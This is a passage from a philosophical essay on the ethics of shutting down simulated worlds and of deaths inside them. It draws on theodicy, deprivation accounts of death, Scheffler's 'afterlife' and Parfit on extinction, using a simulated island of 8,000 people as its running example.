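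Thomson would dispute that a right to life implies a right to stay switched on. But researchers who create people for an experiment and plan to discard them afterwards are hardly in the kidnapped patient's position, because nobody forced them to support anyone and they knew from the start that they would stop. The charge of mass killing is most convincing against these researchers, and less so against a funder who never agreed to pay for more than a year.

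### Shutdown as mercy

An operator might also stop a simulation because the people in it are suffering. Suppose all 8,000 islanders have an incurable disease that will keep them in constant agony until they die. Stopping the machine would be passive euthanasia if it counts as letting die, and active euthanasia if it counts as killing. Rachels thinks it cruel to give this distinction so much weight. He asks why anyone would let a newborn baby die of dehydration and infection over several days but forbid a painless injection. Similarly, leaving the islanders to die of the disease would be crueller than a quick shutdown.

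The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm that someone intends from harm she only foresees, and it can permit the foreseen harm if the reason is good enough. A doctor who gives a dying man morphine for his pain, knowing that it may shorten his life, does not intend his death. But someone who kills as a means to a good end does intend the death, and Thomson notes that writers on the subject call this direct killing. An operator who deletes the islanders to end their pain uses their deaths as his means. If he cut off their electricity to keep a hospital's ventilators working, he would foresee their deaths but would not be using them as a means. Under the doctrine, the merciful deletion is therefore harder to justify than diverting the electricity.

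The operator can avoid this problem by saving the island's state before he stops it. The pain ends as soon as the computation stops, whether or not it ever resumes, so he doesn't have to intend anyone's death. Alexander and Simon apply a legal principle that requires the least restrictive means adequate to a legitimate aim. A pause is enough to stop the pain, so deletion would need a further reason, such as a danger that somebody might restart the island and leave the islanders in agony. But if the operator is certain that nobody will restart it, his better intention makes no difference to what happens to the islanders.

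A doctor usually considers ending a patient's life only when no treatment will help, but an operator may be able to edit the disease out of the island's biology, or at least switch off the pain. If he can do that and shuts the island down anyway, he is like a doctor who has a cure but gives a lethal injection instead. He has a case for a merciful shutdown only if he cannot repair the simulated world, perhaps because nobody understands the program any more.

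Even then, some islanders might prefer to go on living in pain. If 7,000 asked him to stop and 1,000 asked him to continue, shutting down the whole island would kill 1,000 people against their wishes. He could suspend only those who asked, but the other 1,000 would wake up on an island where most of the people they knew were gone.

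## How far the makers answer for deaths inside their world

An operator who never shuts the island down may still have to answer for the deaths that happen while it runs. People call ageing and disease natural causes of death partly because nobody arranged them, but the island's makers arranged the ageing there.

### Accident, murder and neglect

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, applies a similar thought to our own world. If it is a simulation, somebody designed a place where people get tooth decay, children die of Tay-Sachs disease and the Holocaust could happen. The makers either cannot prevent such things or prefer not to. Schwitzgebel thinks the second is more likely, because anyone who can create a world can probably adjust it. He concludes that the makers would be cruel, or at best grossly irresponsible.

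He also thinks this would make our world worse than one in which indifferent natural forces caused the same suffering. Similarly, he says, it is worse for a child to die through murder or neglect than in an unforeseeable accident. Makers owe benevolence to the people in their world because they are responsible for those people's existence and for how happy or miserable those people are.

A murdered child and a child killed by a falling branch lose the same years of life, but only the murdered child was wronged. Similarly, Schwitzgebel's argument suggests that someone may have wronged Ana, but it doesn't show that she lost more by dying of pneumonia than a patient in an unsimulated hospital would. A shutdown seems worse than an illness partly because somebody decided on it, but somebody may have decided on Ana's illness too.

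Philosophers of religion have reached a similar idea through the problem of natural evil, which is suffering that no creature's wrongdoing caused. Theists often explain murder as the misuse of freedom that God gave people, but human freedom doesn't explain an earthquake. In *Natural evil*, Dainton (2018) proposes that programmers designed our world and that God created only the underlying reality. Earthquakes would then result from the programmers' choices, and theists could explain them as they explain murder. In *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Johnson (2011) had already argued that theists who claim to know that God exists are committed to a view like this, which he considers unpalatable. According to Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Dustin Crummett calls the proposal a "subsumption theodicy" because it counts natural evils as moral ones.

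These three philosophers mainly ask whether the proposal clears God of blame, so they say less about how guilty the programmers are. Dainton compares asking why our world contains so much disease to asking why the Grand Theft Auto games contain so much violence. He says the designers are at fault in both cases. But nobody gets hurt in Grand Theft Auto, so the comparison explains where the disease came from without showing that anyone deserves blame for it.

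In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part II* (2012), Johnson imagines building a house with machines in the walls that reach out at random and kill any puppy within range, then making his own dog, Alex, live there. Johnson says he would be a terrible master even if the machines never caught Alex. He would be to blame because he built the danger himself, rather than only failing to protect Alex from it. Johnson aims the example at a God who wrote the laws of physics, but it applies equally to an operator who wrote them.

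### Four degrees of involvement

An operator can be involved in a death inside the simulation to different degrees. He may have written the death into the program, chosen laws that led to it without foreseeing it, declined to prevent it, or been unable to prevent it.

The island's makers wrote ageing into the program. They are like a surgeon who gives each patient an artificial heart and sets it to stop on the patient's eightieth birthday. Every patient dies of heart failure, but nobody who knew about the setting would call the deaths natural.

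The makers might prefer to compare themselves to parents who knowingly risk passing on a gene for a fatal disease of middle age, but such parents usually can't have the same child without the risk, whereas the makers could have given the first islanders longer lives by changing a number. Many people think the parents do nothing wrong, and hardly anyone calls them killers. But if they could remove the gene that easily and left it in for their own convenience, they would be doing something worse than neglect.

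In a world where life evolves, perhaps nobody planned Ana's pneumonia. Dainton points out that makers who are not all-knowing may be unable to predict how a complex living world will develop, and may have to build it and watch. This excuses them only in part. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025), which blames natural evil on free beings who failed to prevent it, argues that almost any unmanaged process of evolution tends towards predation, parasites and starvation, whatever the underlying physics. When food is plentiful, animals multiply until it is scarce again, and natural selection favours creatures that can feed on others. So a maker who starts such a process cannot foresee the particular bacterium that will kill Ana, but he should expect something to kill people like her. Similarly, a drug company that skips its safety trials should expect some patients to die, even though it cannot know which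 ones.

The excuse also no longer applies once the operator sees what is happening. Dainton notes that about 80,000 children a year die of cancer, a disease that is rare in elephants. Elephants have twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, and humans have one. He asks whether an all-powerful God was unable to give humans the same protection. An operator who could edit genomes would face the same question once he knew how elephants are protected.

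From then on, he would be declining to intervene. *The Omission Theodicy* holds that free beings can be to blame for natural evil they didn't cause, if they could have prevented it and culpably failed to. In one of its stories, God appoints angels to tend the Earth, and they abandon the job. In another, aliens could have steered life on Earth away from suffering, but they decide it would take too many resources. The angels seem more clearly negligent because the Earth was their job. An operator who made his world resembles the angels, since he is the reason its inhabitants need looking after. The niece who inherited the island is more like the aliens, at least until she accepts responsibility for it.

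How much we can expect of an operator also depends on how hard it is to help. The island runs so fast that a ten-day illness there would last only 39 outside minutes, and an operator who slept for eight hours would miss four island months. He could hardly be expected to attend to every illness. But switching off ageing takes a single change to the program, and 100 people die each outside day he delays, or 700 if he takes a week to think about it.

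Schwitzgebel calls a maker who cannot intervene in the simulation pathetic, and thinks that launching a world without adequate controls would be a terrible design mistake. A world with billions of suffering people, he says, "needs a good user interface". On this view, the operator is at fault for starting the simulation, just as a man who lets a car without brakes roll down a hill is at fault even though he cannot stop it. Being unable to intervene is a better excuse if the controls failed later despite reasonable precautions, or if somebody else launched the world.

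Facal suggests that makers who leave a simulation to run by itself could have it stop automatically if the suffering became unbearable. But if a plague were killing thousands of people, stopping the simulation would kill the survivors too. An automatic pause would be better, because it would give the operator time to find a cure.

If the operator switched off ageing on the island, births continued at 100 per simulated year and nobody died, the population would double to 16,000 in 80 outside days and reach 44,500 after an outside year. He would then need more than five times the computing capacity, or the islanders would have to have fewer children. That gives him a reason to leave ageing on, though it may not be a good enough one.

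### Defences borrowed from theology

An operator could defend deaths inside his simulation with the arguments theologians use to explain why a good creator might let people suffer and die. In some respects his case is easier. Johnson (2012) says that God may allow an evil for the sake of a greater good only if the evil is logically necessary for it, since God can do anything logically possible. An operator has limited money and knowledge, so he needs to show only that he had no reasonable alternative. But he gets less benefit of the doubt, because nobody is certain that a programmer is benevolent and all-powerful. Schwitzgebel, following Hume, grants that someone already certain of this about God might justifiably believe that all suffering has a purpose.

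One defence is that people need stable laws of nature in order to act. If an operator caught every climber who fell, the islanders could not learn what was dangerous or take responsibility for anyone's safety. A reader of Johnson's posts similarly objected that a world without harmful natural processes would be too paternalistic for people to develop as moral beings. This is a reasonable argument for allowing some accidents, but it doesn't justify ageing, because a law that bodies stop ageing at 30 is as stable as a law that they fail at 80. It doesn't justify most diseases either, because the operator could give everyone a better immune system from the start, without having to perform a miracle whenever somebody caught pneumonia.

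A second defence is that the world as a whole is worth having, even with its deaths. Leibniz thought that ours was the best of all possible worlds. Schwitzgebel considers whether ours is the best world that the simulators' technology allows, but finds this hard to believe when so many improvements look easy. An operator could claim more modestly that the good in his world outweighs the bad. That may be true, but it is a poor answer to parents whose daughter has died of a fever that he could easily have cured.

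*The Omission Theodicy* discusses a principle that would support the parents: God may allow suffering only if the victims themselves ultimately benefit. It questions the principle, because it is sometimes permissible for people to let one individual suffer for a vastly greater good. As a compromise, it suggests that the principle protects persons but not animals. Simulated persons would presumably be protected too. Death makes the principle especially hard to satisfy, because the dead girl has no later life in which to benefit. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about Eleonore Stump's suggestion that God gives each of us only the suffering that offers our best chance to flourish, which would imply that some children's best chance is to starve to death.

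Richard Swinburne argues that natural disasters give people opportunities for courage and compassion. In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III* (2012), Johnson replies that no member of Doctors Without Borders has ever been thankful for a disaster. If a villain were causing earthquakes with a giant laser to give us opportunities for compassion, we would lock him up. A simulation's operator who sent plagues for the same reason would be just as blameworthy.

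People outside the simulation might also benefit. Facal imagines that the makers learn from our suffering how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. He replies that the makers could have used simulated beings without consciousness. Those beings might have behaved too differently for the experiment to work, but researchers outside simulations are not allowed to let patients die of a treatable disease just because the results would be useful.

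The remaining defence is that the islanders' lives are better than no lives at all. The blogger Philosophy Bear presents it as a conversation between a simulator and an inhabitant who accuses her of mistreating him. "Would you prefer you'd never existed?" she asks. He says no, but insists that she could have made things much better. She answers that she has a limited computing budget, and that her funders would withdraw it if she used it only to create blissful lives. His only alternative was therefore never to have existed. Philosophy Bear thinks her conduct is defensible on at least one coherent view of what is good.

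The best defence of ageing on the island is that it lets new people be born. If the computer has room for only 8,000 people, somebody must die before anyone else can be born, so an islander born in the year 500 exists only because earlier islanders died. Over 80 outside days, ageing makes room for 8,000 new people, each of whom can expect 80 years of life.

The defence works better for the decision to create her than for the decision to let her die. Before she was born, the choice may have been between 80 years of life and none, but on the eve of her eightieth birthday it is between dying and living on, and she can ask why she should die. The fact that she would not have existed otherwise does not justify letting her die. Parents who could afford only one child at a time would not be entitled to withhold medicine from the first in order to have a second. And if the operator could move her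 to another computer at a modest cost, lack of room would not be a good reason to let her die either.

Philosophy Bear also considers whether the inhabitants might have consented, or would consent if they knew the full reasons for their situation. But an islander's consent would depend on the alternatives. She would probably choose 80 years over nothing, and might well choose 800 over 80 if the operator could provide them. If she did agree to the terms before entering the island, she must have existed somewhere else first, and her death on the island might return her there.

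### Murder inside the simulation

Suppose Mara, who lives in a simulated town, stabs her neighbour Tom. Mara is the killer, and the operator is an unusually powerful bystander. He could have seen her pick up the knife and stopped her with a few keystrokes, at no risk to himself. Facal thinks simulators would know nearly everything that happened in their worlds, because a simulation they couldn't read would be of no use to them. The operator's failure to act doesn't make Mara less guilty. If a police officer watches a murder she could easily have prevented, the murderer is to blame for the killing and the officer is to blame for not preventing it.

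The operator could say that he was respecting Mara's freedom. Perhaps people's choices matter only if they have real consequences, and a world in which nobody could do serious harm would treat everyone like children. But Johnson doesn't think Hitler's ability to choose to exterminate the Jews was important enough to justify allowing the extermination. Tom also had choices to make, and Mara ended all of them by killing him. Outside simulations, the police stop murderers when they can, and nobody thinks this abolishes free will. The operator could even have let Mara strike and then stopped the bleeding. She would still have tried to kill a man, and would still have had to face him and the court.

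An operator should be careful about how he intervenes. Schwitzgebel suggests that a maker with any control over our world could at least have given Hitler a heart attack. This would probably have saved millions of people, but it would also have been a killing. An operator usually has gentler methods, such as jamming a lock, waking a neighbour or putting an attacker to sleep.

In some simulations, the operator bears some or all of the responsibility for a killing. Dainton distinguishes simulations whose inhabitants choose freely from those whose inhabitants feel free but the program determines their choices. If a programmer wrote the stabbing into Mara's behaviour, he killed Tom and used her to do it. If he only made the townspeople quick-tempered, he shares the responsibility with her.

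A closed simulation that uses no randomness is a harder case. The first time the operator runs it, he may not know that Mara will kill Tom. If he runs it again from the same starting conditions, he knows that she will, and when. He still hasn't made Mara's decision for her, but he has put Tom next door to a woman who he knows will kill him. He therefore bears some responsibility for the death, as a prison governor would if he put a prisoner in a cell with someone he knew would kill him.

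### Rescuing the dead

Philosophy Bear asks whether well-meaning simulators could switch off a world without its inhabitants' consent, and answers that it depends on whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus thought it did not, but Philosophy Bear expects most people to disagree with him after careful thought. If death is harmful, simulators have a reason to keep the world running and to rescue the people who die inside it. Philosophy Bear concludes that if our own simulators are benign and regard involuntary death as a harm, we might expect some kind of afterlife, unless they consider death a tragic necessity. Even if death is harmless, simulators might owe an afterlife to people whose lives were so bad that they would have been better off never living.

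The same reasoning applies to the island's operator. If he refuses to shut it down because death would harm the islanders, he cannot say that the 100 deaths there each day are not his concern.

The operator could rescue an islander by copying her mind just before her brain failed and continuing her life in a second simulated world, in a body that did not age. Her corpse would stay on the island for her children to bury. The rescue would not break the island's laws or interfere with anyone's choices. In a more dangerous world, climbers could still fall and murderers could still kill. So the need for stable laws and the value of freedom may justify an operator in letting people die inside their world, but they don't justify failing to continue those people's lives elsewhere.

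Philosophy Bear's more hopeful explanations of why benevolent simulators would allow hard lives also involve a rescue. In one, the simulators want to create many different people, and can produce a human personality only by letting it grow up in a human world. In another, they want to raise everyone who has ever died, as the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov did, and must simulate many histories to recreate the dead. In both cases, the simulators allow hardship in order to bring particular people into existence, so discarding those people at death would make no sense.

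A rescue might fail, however. If a restored person is always someone new, the woman in the second world is a stranger with the islander's memories. Rescues would also be expensive. The operator would have to run the records as well as store them, which would add 36,500 people to support for every outside year. An operator who could not yet afford that could keep the records and wait for computers to become cheaper.

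If Philosophy Bear's argument succeeds, an operator has the same kind of reason to prevent deaths inside the simulation as to prevent deaths by shutdown. He may still have better excuses for the deaths inside it. He may not have foreseen them or been able to prevent them, or another inhabitant may have done the killing. Those who think killing is worse than letting die can add that he only let the inhabitants die. Few of these excuses apply to a deliberate shutdown, because the operator could have left the machine running.

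But the island's makers can hardly use these excuses for deaths from ageing. They wrote ageing into the program, knew exactly when each islander would die of it, and could have changed it at any time. Their best remaining excuse is that longer lives would have needed a bigger computer. An operator who shuts the island down to save money has much the same excuse.

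## What each kind of death takes from the dead and the living

A driver who kills a man of 95 may be as much to blame as one who kills a girl of nine, but the girl loses more. Similarly, an operator could be equally responsible for an internal death and an external one, even if the two deaths cause very different losses for the people who die and those around them.

### Whether the dead lose anything

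Epicurus thought that death does not harm the dead, because our death has not happened while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs the argument, a harm requires someone who suffers it, something bad that happens to them, and a time when it happens, and Epicurus thought death could not meet all three conditions. He also held that only what makes us suffer can harm us.

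If Epicurus was right, an unannounced shutdown would harm none of the islanders. Ana's pneumonia would harm her because it hurt, but her death from it would not. An internal death would therefore usually be worse for its victim than an external one, and an operator who cared about the islanders would have a reason to delete them painlessly before they grew frail. Most people will be more confident that deleting them would be wrong than that Epicurus's premises are true.

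In *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that something can be bad for a person who does not suffer from it. He imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. The man has everything he now wants and does not mind his condition, yet we think something terrible has happened to him because we compare his condition with the life he would otherwise have had. Nagel thinks death is bad in the same way, even if it feels like nothing and we cannot say when it harms the victim. On this view, known as the deprivation account, death is bad because of the good life it takes away.

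Some of Banks's characters excused a shutdown by saying that the simulated people had only gone back to not existing. The Roman poet Lucretius argued similarly that nobody minds the ages before their birth, so nobody should mind the ages after their death. Nagel replies that a man who dies would otherwise have gone on living, but he could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been somebody else. A simulated person could have lived earlier, since the operator could have started the same program a year sooner. But that would not have made her life any longer, so the late start took nothing from her.

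Even someone who sides with Epicurus can think a shutdown harmful in some sense. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), points out that continuing to live can be good for a person even if dying is not bad for her, because she exists while she enjoys the extra years. By shutting down the island, the operator would prevent something good for 8,000 people.

On the simplest version of the deprivation account, we measure a death by subtraction:

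value of a death for a person = value of the life she had − value of the life she would otherwise have had

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Hilda dies at 25 after a life worth 250 units. Otherwise she would have had 25 more good years, worth another 250, and then five years of suffering, worth −50. The longer life would have been worth 450, so her death has a value of 250 − 450, or −200. If she had had only suffering ahead of her, the value would have been positive, meaning that death would have been good for her.

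In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan objects that if we measure how bad a death is by subtracting the value of the life someone had from the value of the longer life she would have had, the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist. He therefore gives a future good less weight if the person who dies has only weak ties of memory, intention and character to the later self who would have enjoyed it. A newborn has the most years to lose but hardly any such ties, so on this view death is a smaller misfortune for a newborn than for a young woman.

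McMahan counts psychological ties only between states of the same functioning brain, so his view applies to the islanders only if a simulated brain counts as a brain. *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis* argues that requiring the original brain already fits poorly with using psychological ties to weigh how bad a death is.

### The island's lost years

On the first morning, the 8,000 islanders have an average of 40 years left, so a permanent shutdown then would take 320,000 life-years from them. If the operator leaves the machine running, the same people die over the next 80 days, but each first lives every year her body allows, so her death takes nothing from her. This explains why the shutdown looks like a catastrophe and the 80 days look uneventful.

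McMahan's weighting lowers the figure for the shutdown but doesn't change the contrast. The 500 children under five have an average of 77.5 years ahead of them, or 38,750 in total. Even if their losses counted for nothing, the shutdown would still take more than 280,000 years of life from everyone else.

The contrast depends on assuming that nobody could have lived past 80. The operator could edit the program to let people live longer, and the losses would then look different.

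| How long the islanders would otherwise have lived | Years lost in one death at 80 | Years lost if all 8,000 die at 80 | Years lost in a shutdown on the first morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 0 | 0 | 320,000 |
| 100 years | 20 | 160,000 | 480,000 |
| 1,000 years | 920 | 7,360,000 | 7,680,000 |
| Without limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Whichever finite lifespan we use for comparison, the shutdown takes 320,000 more years of life than ageing does, because it kills people at an average age of 40 instead of 80. The relative difference shrinks as that lifespan grows. If people would otherwise die at 80, the shutdown accounts for the whole loss, but if they would otherwise live a thousand years, it is only about 4 per cent worse than letting everyone die at 80.

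Ageing also keeps shortening the lives of people not yet born. If the islanders could have lived to 100, they would lose a total of 2,000 life-years every outside day by dying at 80. After 240 days, the years lost to ageing would equal those lost to the shutdown.

If life has no limit, we can no longer measure the loss from death by subtracting one total from another. McMahan's weighting helps here too. If each further year counted, say, 1 per cent less than the year before, an endless future would be worth 100 full years to the person who lost it. An islander who died at 80 would lose a great deal, but a finite amount.

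Bernard Williams doubted that missing an endless future would be a loss to anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people who lived long enough would run out of the desires that gave them a reason to go on, and could replace them only by ceasing to be who they were. Critics answer that people can take up new interests without dropping the old ones, and that changing gradually is not dying. Even if Williams was right about a billion years, the operator can't conclude from his argument that people would be bored with life by 80.

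### Choosing the alternative

Nagel thinks the usual human lifespan has little to do with whether death is a misfortune. If people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and as things are it may just be a more common one. McMahan objects that we can imagine any number of futures for a person who has died, including horrible ones, so to judge what she lost we should ask what would actually have happened to her.

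How much a death takes from the person who dies depends on what we suppose would have happened otherwise. In one of McMahan's examples, Mort dies at 30 of a haemorrhage caused by cancer. If we remove only the haemorrhage, he would have died in agony a few days later, so his death looks almost merciful. If we remove the cancer, he would have had a long life. McMahan proposes removing the whole chain of causes that led to the death, while keeping the laws of nature and any dangers unconnected to that chain.

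If an operator deletes the island at noon, and a flood would have destroyed the computer at midnight, the flood is an independent danger. The deletion therefore took only about half an island year from each person, or roughly 4,000 years in all. But if the danger at midnight was a second technician with the same order to delete the island, both deletions belong to one chain of causes. We should then calculate the loss as if neither deletion would have happened, which makes it 320,000 years again. McMahan reasons the same way about a cavalry officer whom one enemy soldier shoots a few seconds before another would have.

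For deaths from ageing, McMahan rules out futures in which ageing stops, because such a world would differ too much from the actual one. This is sensible when stopping ageing would mean remaking human biology, but on the island the operator could stop it by changing a number. An islander would see a law of nature break, but the change would be unremarkable to the operator and would break no law of the operator's own world.

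McMahan allows that other comparisons can help in deciding what to do. Mort's doctors can prevent the haemorrhage but not the cancer, so they should consider the few days they could give him. Similarly, an islander who tells a widow that her husband had his full 80 years is comparing his life with the only lives anyone there could have given him. An operator who could have added 20 years could not truthfully tell her that he had his full span.

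People don't necessarily lose every good an operator could conceivably have given them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody seems to be harmed by not being a genius, though a genius might have had a better life. One explanation is that such goods were never at all likely. Perhaps a ten-thousand-year life that would bankrupt the operator is like genius in this respect, but 20 more years at the cost of some extra memory chips seem more like eyeglasses, which a person could easily have been given.

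An operator could also manipulate the comparison by changing the islanders' lifespans before the shutdown. If he edits the program in the morning so that everyone will die the next day, shutting the island down that evening takes very little by itself. If he instead switches off ageing that morning, the shutdown is far worse than if he had left ageing alone. McMahan's version of the Faust story has this second form. Faust drinks an elixir of youth, and a bus kills him the same day along with his equally old friend Fred. McMahan says that Faust's death is worse than Fred's, but that Faust is no more unfortunate overall, since missing out on the elixir was a misfortune for Fred. To judge the operator's effect on the islanders, we should therefore add up everything he did to their lifespans, not just the shutdown.

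We should also compare both kinds of death with the same alternative. If we take an 80-year lifespan as given when an islander dies of ageing, but compare a shutdown with all the centuries the computer could have kept her alive, external death will seem worse because we have used a different comparison for each.

Even the right figure for what the victim lost does not measure how wrong a killing was. If the operator deletes a woman a week before her eightieth birthday, he may take only a week from her. But McMahan argues in *Death, Killing, and War* that the badness of a death for its victim cannot adequately explain why killing is wrong.

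### Fear, pain and grief

Ana was frightened, fought for breath and left neighbours who missed her. The islanders know the exact day they will die, so dread may spoil their last months, and each death leaves a family in mourning. An unannounced shutdown causes no fear beforehand, and no one survives it to mourn.

Grief seems to favour the shutdown slightly. If each death on the island made ten people grieve for a year, 80 days of ageing would cause 80,000 years of mourning. A shutdown would prevent all of it, but only because the people who would have mourned would be dead or never born. The deprivation account already allows for their sadness, because losing a year of grief is a smaller loss than losing a happy year. Most bereaved people still have lives worth living. Nobody thinks better of a gunman for killing an entire family, even though he may leave fewer mourners than one who kills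 a single child.

Ana's neighbours grieve partly because of what she has lost. Epicurus would have thought that mourners are sorry only for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them, on his view, to a collector who has lost a treasured stamp, since the stamp is no worse off. Nagel's discussion of betrayal suggests a better explanation of grief. Discovering that a friend has betrayed us makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and it would have been bad even if we had never found out. When a shutdown leaves nobody to grieve, the islanders have lost just as much.

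A shutdown can also cause fear. If the operator announced it one outside hour in advance, the islanders would have about 15 days to be terrified, though they could also say goodbye. Without warning, everybody would stop in the middle of something. McMahan thinks death is worse when it makes a person's earlier efforts pointless. An islander who expects to die at 80 can plan for it and finish what she has begun, but a shutdown also kills the medical student who has spent six years preparing for work she will never do.

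### The end of everyone

When an islander dies at 80, her daughter can finish the boat her mother was building, and her pupils can correct the mistakes in her book. A shutdown leaves nobody in that world to do either. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people rely on their successors more than they realise. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after our own deaths. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

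His other scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, involves no violence. Everyone becomes infertile, so no one is born, but nobody dies early. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife* explains, Scheffler expects people to respond with "apathy, anomie, and despair" and to stop believing that many activities are worthwhile. Knowing that we ourselves will die does not usually affect us like this. He concludes that our confidence that others will live after us does more to make things matter to us than any belief in our own life after death.

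Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* questions whether we need to believe that humanity will continue. Some people might carry on gardening and seeing their friends without that belief. The gloom readers feel about the asteroid may also come partly from the horrible way it ends the world.

Islanders will not despair over a shutdown they don't expect, so the infertility scenario is a better guide to an announced shutdown, or to an operator who stops all births. But Scheffler also thinks people care about what happens after their deaths even if they will never experience it. In a passage quoted by the ethics institute IEET, he says that few of us would be indifferent to the asteroid just because we would not be around to see it. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the book compare the world after one's death to a party one had to leave early, which would continue after an islander dies at 80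 but not after a shutdown.

A story of McMahan's suggests how a shutdown could be a loss for people who have already died. A man is on holiday in a remote place when his life's work collapses at home on Friday. The news would have reached him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. McMahan thinks the man suffered a misfortune without knowing it, and doubts it would have mattered if the collapse had come just after his death. If he is right, a shutdown in the island's year 500 is a misfortune even for the 50,000 islanders who have already died, or at least for those who hoped their work would last.

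Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. He expected most people to think the opposite, as the online article *Derek Parfit* explains.

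Killing 99 per cent of the islanders would mean 7,920 deaths, and killing the remaining 80 would take only about 3,200 more life-years from those now alive. But if those 80 could rebuild the population, their deaths would also prevent many future lives. If the simulation ran uninterrupted for one outside year, islanders would live 2,920,000 years in total, 2,600,000 of them lived by people not yet born on the first morning.

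The Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes an experimental test of Parfit's prediction, comparing a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people with one that killed everybody. A large majority thought the bigger difference was between no catastrophe and the partial one. But when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and reminded them that humanity could recover only from the partial catastrophe, significantly more agreed with Parfit that the bigger difference was between the partial catastrophe and the total one. Warren's *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes* (2019) attributes the original answers to reliance on gut feelings. The experiment shows that people overlook long-term consequences, but it can't show whether lives that never begin are losses.

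The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, destroy rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She is a contractualist, which means roughly that she asks whether we could justify our principles to each person they affect, and she thinks only the last two objections count. An unannounced shutdown causes no trauma, so on her view the case against it rests on the deaths of the 8,000. Beard and Kaczmarek reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) that merely possible people may have claims on us too.

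Jonathan Glover imagines an infertility pill that would give everyone alive the best possible life but leave no next generation. According to the philosopher Melinda Roberts in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), McMahan thinks that taking the pill would make things worse, and that this must be because of the people who could have had good lives but will never exist. Roberts agrees that possible people matter for their own sakes, but she denies that all their losses count. She defends the principle that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists at some time in that outcome.

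This principle explains the common belief that we should not create a child who will be miserable, because that child would exist and suffer, but that we have no duty to create a happy one. If we apply it to the island, we count all 320,000 years that the shutdown takes from the living and none of the years that unborn islanders would have had.

None of these philosophers thinks that a loss counts only if someone is left to notice it. Finneron-Burns and Roberts can count what the islanders lose because the islanders existed. They disagree with Parfit about losses that belong to nobody who ever exists. The end of the island's language and music is harder to classify. Insofar as islanders wanted them to survive, it is a loss for those islanders. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports that some philosophers also regard humanity itself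 as a valuable thing to conserve. They could say the same of the islanders' way of life, even if no islander had ever thought about its future.

### Another island of 8,000

An operator who has shut down one island could start another, with 8,000 new people and the same mix of ages. The new people would have 320,000 years ahead of them in total, as many as the shutdown took. If only the total number of good years matters, he would have made up for the loss.

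The trouble with this becomes clear if he deletes the island every morning and starts another, whose inhabitants have memories of a past they never lived. The computer still simulates 8,000 years of life a day, or 640,000 in 80 days. On the original island, those years would have gone to about 16,000 people, half of them alive at the start and half born later. Now about 640,000 people get roughly a year each. No moment has to feel any worse, but hundreds of thousands of people lose almost everything they were looking forward to.

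The deprivation account explains why the new islanders do not make up for the old ones. A woman whom the operator deletes at 30 gets back none of the 50 years she lost when he creates a stranger. McMahan goes further and says he would lose all reason for self-interested concern about the future even if a perfect replica replaced him. He does think creating a happy person is good for that person, so the second island may be a good thing. But it benefits different people and gives nothing back to the first islanders, just as a murderer who later becomes a father gives nothing back to his victim.

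*Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good* offers a reply for those who want to count new lives equally. It asks readers to imagine being one of the earliest people ever and choosing between preventing 10,000 untimely deaths and very slightly reducing the risk of extinction, which would help an expected 100 million people. In an imagined discussion, everyone thinks it obvious that reducing the risk is better. This is persuasive as long as we picture those millions as already existing and needing help. Roberts could answer that if the early person prevents the 10,000 deaths instead, most of those millions never exist, and nobody has lost anything by not being born.

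Suppose an operator has enough money either to save the present island of 8,000 people from a flood or to let it drown and start two new islands of the same size. If all lives count equally, he should start the new islands. Most of us would want him to save the 8,000 people who already exist, even if we would also be glad for 16,000 others to live. We can favor existing people and still place some value on new ones, so someone who rejects the trade can still think that the loss of all future generations would matter.

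Ageing on the island also replaces people, because the deaths it causes make room for babies. If a second island cannot make up for the deaths in a shutdown, babies cannot make up for the years the operator could have given the old. But the babies keep the island's families, language and unfinished work going, which a new island of strangers would not. The operator could copy the old island's books onto the new one, and people there might learn to love them, but nobody there would remember the people who wrote them.

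## What simulated persons could claim as rights

If the 8,000 living islanders have a stronger claim on the operator's money than 16,000 strangers he could create, they may have other claims on him too. If they learned that he existed and could send him one letter, they would surely ask him not to delete them and to keep the computer running. They might also ask him to save their state if he had to stop, to cure the dying, to warn them if he planned to end their world, and otherwise to stay out of their affairs.

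| Claim | Which death it guards against | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be deleted | External | Refrain |
| To go on running | External, including from neglect or lack of money | Pay for electricity and repairs |
| To have one's state preserved | External, and internal if he makes the record in time | Pay for storage |
| To be rescued | Internal | Step in, and perhaps pay for longer lives |
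| To be left alone | Either kind, if his meddling would cause it | Refrain |
| To be told of a planned end | Neither, but it lets people prepare or object | Tell the truth |

The claims not to be deleted and to be left alone require only restraint from an operator, which is as easy with 8,000 people as with one. Running, storing and rescuing people takes resources, which he might not have. If he can't pay next month's electricity bill, he can still avoid deleting anyone by saving the island and stopping the machine. But a saved state that nobody restarts is as bad for the islanders as deletion, so restraint alone does not protect them for long.

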